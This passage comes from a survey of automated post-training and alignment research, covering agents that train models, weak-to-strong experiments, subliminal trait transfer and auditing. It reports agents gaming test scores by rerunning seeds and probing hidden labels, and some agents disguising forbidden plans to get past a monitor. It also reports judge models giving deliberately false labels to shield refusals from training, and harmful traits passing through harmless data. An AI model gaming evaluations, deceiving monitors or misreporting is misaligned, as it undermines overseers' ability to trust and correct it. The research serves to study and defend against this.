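| All except training | 20.2 |
| None | 26.7 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that every skill contributes. But three of the four incomplete sets did worse than no skills, which is strange if each skill adds something useful. The instructions may depend on one another, so that removing one leaves the agent with directions it cannot follow. The differences may also be partly noise, since each figure covers only seven pairings and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

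Their counts of failed commands are easier to interpret. With the full set of skills, 7.6% of evaluation commands failed. That share rose to 22.8% without the evaluation skill and to 19.6% without the logging and planning skill. The second increase was mainly because the agent lost track of which model it should be testing and which fixes had already worked. Removing the data skill raised the share of failed training commands from 7.2% to 12.7%.

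Yu and colleagues also had a model label what the agent did in each cycle. Results improved in 8 of 26 cases after the agent chose data that resembled the test, in 7 of 31 after it changed the chat template, and in only 1 of 35 after it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The agent usually continued from its best model so far (322 times) instead of starting again from the base model (133 times), probably because a fresh start takes longer.

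AutoTrainess makes it harder to say what counts as cheating. Its rules forbid copying any part of a test question into the training data, but they also direct the agent to read test questions with their correct answers, work out what its model gets wrong and build examples to fix it. PostTrainBench listed a version of this as a contamination strategy when Opus 4.6 did it. Even an agent that obeys every rule can run the test as often as it likes and keep the highest-scoring model. The scores therefore do not come from a strictly held-out test, one that whoever trained the model could neither see nor optimise for.

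### Results since the first leaderboard

Specialised tools can make more difference than a better model. GLM-4.7 in OpenCode scored 7.5% on the original benchmark, the same as the untrained models. *ANDES* (2026) reports 33.4% for GLM-4.7 with a custom set of tools, including one that diagnoses what the model being trained lacks and generates data to address it.

A developer can also train the agent itself to do this work. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, researchers had leading models carry out hundreds of training tasks and kept 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and improved its model. The sessions they discarded contained recurring mistakes. Some agents trained repeatedly on tiny datasets without teaching the model to mark the end of its answer, so the model never stopped writing. Others tried one recipe after another without reading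 any failed answers, or submitted the final model in the wrong format.

The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller agents on the sessions they had kept. The larger one, with 35 billion weights, more than doubled its score. The researchers ran it alongside other models, including GLM-5.2, which led the benchmark's public leaderboard in July 2026.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |
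| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after training on the sessions | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before | 13.1 |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from March. All of the agents had the AutoTrainess skills, and the researchers had already downloaded useful datasets for them, including ones that other agents had found in published runs. The order is also uncertain, because the two GPT models ran at medium reasoning effort and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek at maximum. The researchers' own runs did not include the strongest closed models of late 2026. (OpenAI has published its models' scores on a shorter version, PostTrainBench-Lite, which a later section covers.)

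All of these scores are well below the official models' 51.1%, but ten hours on one processor is very little compute for post-training. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had eight GPUs each for 104 hours, or about 3,300 GPU-hours in total. The agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into one model that did well on six tests, so they could not sacrifice one skill for another. The experiment cost about $12,000.

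| Model | Six tests the agents could use | Hidden tests of the same skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The result is best read as a tie between the agents' model and the official release. Under the settings the agents worked with, their model scored 66.1 and the official release scored 66.4. Matching an official release on a whole set of skills is still far beyond anything in the March results, and the tie held on tests the agents did not know existed.

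Zhou and colleagues also relied less on detecting cheating afterwards. The agents worked in a sandbox, could not change the evaluation program, and received data only after the system had removed benchmark questions from it. They could not use a stronger model as a teacher, although stronger models had written much of the public data the agents used.

The experiment changed the agent, the budget and the software together, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference. People had also built much of what the agents used, including working code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation and merging, and a system that handled crashed jobs and stored checkpoints. The result comes from one campaign on one small model. The official version it matched dates from July 2025 and has to serve many uses that the six tests don't cover.

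The agents made every research decision themselves, and Zhou and colleagues used the records of 500 jobs to assess those decisions. The agents shared work effectively, and every new best model after hour 21 combined training by several of them. They were good at finding data that was badly formatted, too long or too easy, but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. Their ideas were also very similar. Within the first hour, all four had settled on the same public collection of reasoning examples, and they then tested few alternatives.

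## Giving an agent the choice of method

The agents on PostTrainBench made their own decisions, but they mostly applied training recipes that people had already worked out. In two experiments published in 2026, Anthropic researchers asked agents to come up with the method. Both experiments concern alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

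People may one day have to train models that are better than they are at the task, and some of the labels they provide will be wrong. Researchers can study this problem now by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The small model was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the larger one was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. The main task was to pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

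The measure of success was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% then has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers set the human baseline of 0.23 by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels that the teacher was confident about. Each agent then got a sandbox, working code for those methods, a forum shared with the other agents, and access to a server that scored its predictions. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including both the calls to Claude and the computing for training.

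Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then continued on the full set at half the learning rate, and scored 0.68. Another kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar texts internally, and scored 0.75. A more elaborate method combined the predictions of 16 separately trained copies of the student and scored 0.93.

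Each agent started with a different vague direction, such as changing the weight given to each example. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached a little under three times the human score instead of more than four times. A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse in early trials, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea in a small experiment.

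### How far the April methods carried over

The 0.97 does not come from a strictly held-out test. The agents never had the test labels, but they could request a score as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a tuning set. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting the rest unchanged and checking whether the score rose. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure of.

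Agents found other shortcuts on the two reserve tasks, which involved checking mathematics answers and computer programs. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. Another ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. A limit on submissions helped only when it was as low as about ten.

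A better test is whether a method found on chat answers also works on the reserve tasks. The researchers allowed new settings but no changes to the method. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

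The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people found more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the leading method may never have been tested on a production model. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the untrained student's preferences between answers, which were too weak on the production data to be useful. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only tried making the model choose a single letter, A or B. Another method might still work, but there is no evidence yet that any of the April methods helps a production model.

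The comparison with people is also more limited than the scores of 0.97 and 0.23 suggest. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The experiment shows that a large automated search can beat carefully tuned published methods on a problem with a clear score, but not what the two researchers would have found with the same freedom and time.

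### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt followed the same steps.

1. **Survey.** Before the search begins, four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the literature and write up each relevant method as a short set of instructions.
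2. **Proposal.** Five research agents work on the same failure in parallel. Each one reads the survey and the current leaderboard, chooses a method and writes a short paper about it, covering the loss, the data and the settings but no results. The system freezes the paper before training, so the agent cannot change its explanation to suit the outcome.
3. **Code check.** A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and looks for forbidden data. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any way that matters. If the agent edits the code later, it needs a new approval.
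4. **Training.** The code trains the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200.
5. **Scoring.** A separate program tests the trained model and returns only overall scores. The agents never see the test questions. One further benchmark plays no part in the score, and its data sits in a user account that the agents' account cannot open.

The agent then posts its result and code to a shared forum and starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried. A run lasts 48 hours or until the scores level off. For nine of the ten failures, the agents made about 150 to 220 attempts.

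This design closes some of the gaps in the April experiment. An agent hands in a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so it cannot work out labels by changing one prediction at a time.

The rules also forbid training on text from Claude or from any model larger than the one being trained. Without this ban, an agent could have Claude write a few thousand good answers and fine-tune the small model on them. The score would rise, but only because Claude already behaves well, and the method wouldn't work for a model that has no better model to learn from.

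Most methods (74%) therefore used the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives the correct arrival time for the train in the earlier example, 17:25, but changes its answer to 17:35 when the user insists. The agent can train the model to give its original answer under pressure too. The agent doesn't need a stronger model to supply that answer, because the model being trained already produces it without pressure.

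The best method for this fault, called sycophancy, was a form of self-distillation. The agent made a less sycophantic copy of the model by adjusting the copy's internal activations as it generated text, then used that copy as the teacher for the original. The choice of loss seems to have mattered more than the choice of data. When Chen and colleagues restricted agents to plain supervised fine-tuning, with free choice of data, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. Allowing a distillation loss raised this to 18.7%, and removing all the extra restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

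### The scoring rule

Each failure had between three and five benchmarks that counted towards the score. For each of them, the share of the gap closed is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect score. One hallucination benchmark started at 0.577, so raising it to 0.75 would close 0.173/0.423, or 41%, of the gap.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is the nth root of their product. Suppose that a method closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks:

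geometric mean = (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.31

arithmetic mean = (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.40

The geometric mean gives the agent a reason to work on its weakest result. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the geometric mean to 0.39, while raising the 0.6 to 0.7 lifts it only to 0.33. The arithmetic mean would rise to 0.43 either way. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero.

Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is processing), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. They repeated the experiment for jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score,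 but on average the winning methods changed almost nothing on benchmarks they had not been scored on.

A method also had to pass a check on general ability, which used samples of questions from MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), and IFEval (following exact instructions). A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

### What the agents achieved

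The agents found an accepted method that improved the score for every failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
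| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
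| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For each failure, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then chose one leading method per failure and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still helped. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents awkward situations for another and a judge rates the second model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods improved the rating in almost every case.

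The audits suggest that the last part of each search achieved little. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method brought it down to 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers made this comparison for only these two failures.

The effect on general ability is less reassuring. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. With the reward hacking method, scores on school arithmetic also fell by 10 points. All ten methods still passed the check, because the samples were so small that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain why IFEval scores fell for all ten methods.

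The paper's claims became more modest after publication. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods worked "while preserving general capability", then changed this to "largely preserving". They also stopped calling the benchmarks objective and added "one-shot" to the abstract's description of the human proposals. They retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "Reliably" and limiting the claim to faults that already have good tests. They don't explain the change in the main text, but the new title fits the evidence better, given the IFEval results and the failure of methods developed on a single benchmark.

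### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30, which covered seven of the ten failures. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

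The agents had about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not test their ideas or revise them after seeing a score. This difference matters particularly for the check on general ability. If an agent's method damages the model's arithmetic, the agent can lower the learning rate and try again, but a researcher's proposal with the same problem scored zero. For three of the seven failures, none of the researchers' ideas both passed the check and improved the score.

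The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which makes it too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size is too small to explain the largest gaps, but it could matter where the human idea scored close to the agents' figure.

The most striking comparison is on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the agents' best results over several runs, while the 20% is an average over proposals from six people, good and bad. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best human idea must have closed well over half of the gap. Both that idea and the agents' best method centered on training the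 model to give its own honest answers under pressure, so much of the agents' advantage probably came from being able to refine an idea by trial and error.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people and agents divide the work rather than compete directly. People would build the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. The costs make this attractive. A researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for a proposal that takes eight hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. But the $4 covers only the calls to Claude, so it is not comparable with the $22 from April, which included the processors.

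Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. The agents began with one researcher's proposal in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the results were similar. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, so this does not show that human ideas were useless. The result seems to conflict with the April experiment, where different starting points helped a great deal, but the starting points were vague hints in April and complete proposals in August. When five agents working on jailbreaks each received a different proposal, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

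### Larger models and a version of Claude

Training a small model for half an hour is very different from producing a model that a company would release, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for a week each. Twelve agents worked on each model, and each agent had eight H100 processors. The agents tried to improve ten kinds of safety at once, using scores from Petri audits, and both models improved on all ten.

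The main obstacle was that a model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100 on a modified form of the geometric mean. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but it failed the researchers' checks because the model had begun to refuse too many requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed for this reason. An agent scored on safety alone would have had an incentive to make the model less useful.

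In the final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a production model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%.

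Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors the agent, because production training must address far more than ten known faults. Sonnet 5 also used the Petri audit as its target, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit. The small-model experiments had a separate benchmark to guard against this overlap. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model at this stage would normally undergo.

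### Cheating, and problems without a score

After the main runs, a monitoring system read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every case that looked suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. Only one of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

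The 39 cases are a minimum, because the count includes only cases the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most cases, on the grounds that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of later models.

People may not do much better at checking. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three similar projects, each of which produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the records often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also sometimes raised the score in ways that missed the point of the task.

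Both Anthropic experiments used problems for which a program could calculate a score, but many alignment problems have no such score. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research on such problems will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. If agents learn to produce work that reviewers accept, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. Chen and colleagues' agents did make similar choices, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique.

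## How faults pass from one model to the next

A model that trains another can pass on its faults along with its skills. Some faults, such as an overused word, are visible in the training data, but others pass through data that looks harmless.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preference for an animal from lists of numbers. They named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

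1. **Teacher.** A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
2. **Filter.** The researchers discard every answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. **Student.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the prompt about cats.
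4. **Test.** They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Nief and colleagues tested subliminal learning on Qwen2.5-7B with several animals. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% with its default prompt. They found no effect for dolphins. Cloud and colleagues also found that student models acquired harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), subliminal learning differs from model collapse in that it takes only one round of training and need not make the student less capable.

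The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so the order and context of the numbers probably matter more in OLMo.

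### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose it answers number questions with a + b and animal questions with b, and both weights start at 0. Training on animals raises the teacher's b to 1, so the teacher answers number questions with 1 as well. The student trains only on those number answers. Both weights affect its error equally, so training raises them together until each reaches 0.5. The student then matches the teacher on numbers, but its answer to animal questions has risen from 0 to 0.5.

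More generally, let d be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how much each weight affects the outputs used for training. One step on the squared error changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs. In a student with different starting weights, b might do something unrelated to animals, and the guarantee disappears.

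The theorem covers one training step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the pull towards the trait stayed weak but positive throughout training in a small image-recognition experiment. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in many of the number experiments only its prompt was changed.

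Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for those cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait's effect. The shift also helps predict which traits transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding it directly to the original model never produced a preference for that animal, and the students didn't learn the preference either.

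### When traits transfer

The effect depends on the training setup and the prompt. The wolf experiment used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak when the adapter was very small or very large, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. When the researchers removed the default system prompt used in training, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

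Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning without an adapter, by training all 160 million weights of a model, although Nief and colleagues had earlier concluded that it is an artefact of adapters. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but can happen when they don't. The table shows their results for students trained on numbers. The control students learned from a teacher with no added preference.

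| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues warn that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text. Ordinary text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) cite work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

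Transfer through on-policy distillation depends less on a shared starting model. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of the reason is that the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability as a possible next word even when the student's text never mentions bears, and the student learns to do the same. Leaving animal names out of the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

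Merging specialists that started from the same checkpoint as the student therefore meets the condition under which traits pass most easily.

### Harmful behaviour through harmless data

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give harmful answers on one kind of task, such as medical advice. Each teacher then trained a student model on harmless prompts. For students trained by fine-tuning, another model first removed any of the teacher's answers that looked harmful or incoherent.

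The student, Llama 3.1 8B, originally gave coherent but harmful answers to 6.7% of the test questions, and the teachers did so for 83.3%. After training, the students' rates were:

| Training method | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The results for everyday requests may include some visible harm, because the filter could have missed subtly bad advice. This is much less likely with mathematics, but the rate still rose almost fourfold. During on-policy distillation, Askin and colleagues discarded 15–20% of the student's own text as harmful, and the student still ended up with about the same rate.

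Good behaviour can pass from one model to another in the same way. When Askin and colleagues used a well-behaved teacher to train harmful student models, the students' behaviour returned almost to normal.

A judge model can pass on a trait too, even though it writes none of the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers calculated how much a prompt about loving cats raised the judge's probability for each sequence, then labelled the sequence with the largest increase as better and the one with the smallest as worse. Training on these labels increased the student's preference for cats, and swapping the labels reduced it. The effect varied across animals. The setup is close to a worst case, because the researchers used the judge's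 exact probabilities to choose the labels. An ordinary judge that only names the better answer might pass on less.

### The goblins in GPT-5.5

A more visible fault reached a model in public use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins through several versions of GPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in responses to them as in other responses.

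The original cause was a reward OpenAI used to train the model to be playful in its Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI does not say whether the score came from a judge model, a conventional reward model or something else.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit of using words like "goblin" grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. OpenAI describes how model-written data could then have spread the habit further. Rewarded answers contain such words, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns to use the words more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

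That makes the explanation plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment comparing versions of the model trained with and without those examples. GPT-5.5 also began training before the company had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. The evidence establishes that the reward started the habit and that model-written data could have passed it on, but not how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from that data.

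OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to its coding tool. Counting words in the data would have exposed the problem only after someone knew which word to look for.

### False labels from judge models

The judging errors described earlier mostly come from weak or biased assessment. A judge can also identify the right label in its reasoning and then give the wrong one, as *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* reports (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, July 2026).

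The judges had to decide whether another model had followed its instructions. In all 18 records it had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62–86% of calls. When told that the opposite label would be penalised, the models had a much lower error rate, 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The records and the correct label were the same in both cases. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and gave the effect on future training as its reason for the false label.

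A stricter definition of the label reduced the errors but led several judges to refuse the task. Adding an official option to abstain also helped, though some judges still gave false labels.

Four models from other developers gave the wrong label in only 1–14% of calls. Lynch and colleagues caution against using these rates to rank developers, because they chose cases that involve values Claude models tend to defend. They also did not train a model on the false labels, so the experiment shows how false labels can arise but not how they would affect a student model.

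### Checking the grades

A developer can have a model from another family grade the same answers and send disagreements to a person. This would probably have exposed many of the false labels in Lynch and colleagues' experiment, but it does not expose errors that both models make. The developer should also avoid telling the judge how its labels will be used, although this only partly helps. One Claude model still gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls when the prompt left out the consequences.

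Human spot checks need a stated sample size. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label in a random sample, a person needs to check 29 labels if 10% are wrong, 299 if 1% are wrong, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are wrong, assuming they recognise every error. A random sample can also miss a fault concentrated in one part of the data. A sample of 299 ChatGPT responses would have included only about seven from the Nerdy personality, so each type of task needs its own sample.

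Spot checks can also show that a model was wrongly flagged. When UK AISI tested whether models would spontaneously sabotage research, its judge flagged a few cases, but staff who read them attributed the flags to errors by the judge.

No number of spot checks would find a preference hidden in lists of numbers. For that, the developer has to test the student.

### Checking the student

In a behavioural audit, auditors put the trained model in many situations and look for unwanted behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on five models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The team had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is little evidence of whether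 the procedure would catch a model that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test.

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest several ways to improve an audit. The auditor should test the student with the system prompts used in training and with others, since a trait can disappear when the prompt changes. A control student, trained on data from a teacher without the suspected fault, shows which changes come from the fault and which from training in general. The auditor should test the student as well as the teacher, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

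If a fault never appears in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The timing of a test also matters. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that some traits rose sharply during training and then faded. Testing only the final model would miss these traits, which is a problem if an earlier checkpoint later serves as a teacher.

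Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to prevent the transfer. Rewording the prompts was unreliable, but a penalty for drifting from the original model, strongest early in training, worked better. When students learned from a teacher's mathematical reasoning, the penalty cut the average rise in the trait's probability from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. However, Kitkana and Arora found that the same method did not stop the transfer in their image experiment.

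An audit can miss a trait that nobody thinks to test for. To find such traits, Hu and colleagues search for a prompt that would make the original model likely to write the training data. In 18 of 20 attempts on number lists, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The method assumes that a prompt can describe the trait. It also found traits that the student had not learned, so a positive result is a reason to test the student but doesn't prove a fault.

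Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. They have one teacher write data for several unrelated tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each task's data, and compare how the weights change. The weights should move toward a hidden trait by about the same amount every time, but toward a useful skill by amounts that vary with the task. Suppose three copies move by 10, 2 and 6 in the direction of a skill, and by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 in the direction of a trait. The average is larger for the skill (6, compared with 1 for the trait), but dividing each average by the variance of the three amounts gives about 0.6 for the skill and 200 for the trait.

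Exaggerating the change in that direction made the model bring up the animal in answers on other subjects, which revealed the trait. But the calculation always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to examine the exaggerated model and decide whether its behaviour is a fault.

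## Reading a company's claim that one model trained another

A developer can run these checks on its own models because it has the weights and the training data. Outsiders usually have only an announcement and some test scores. In the best-known announcement, from July 2026, OpenAI said that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

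### The claim and the prompt

A presenter at OpenAI's launch presentation said that "5.6 Sol actually autonomously post-trained Luna", according to *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch* in the newsletter firesidealpha. The presenter then showed a short prompt that a researcher had used to get Sol to "kick off a post-training job for Luna".

The launch post of 9 July doesn't make the same claim. In it, OpenAI says that its researchers use GPT-5.6 to diagnose failures, run experiments and interpret results, but doesn't say how Luna was trained. The claim is also missing from the sections on training and self-improvement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests. The main evidence is therefore a remark on stage and a picture of a prompt.

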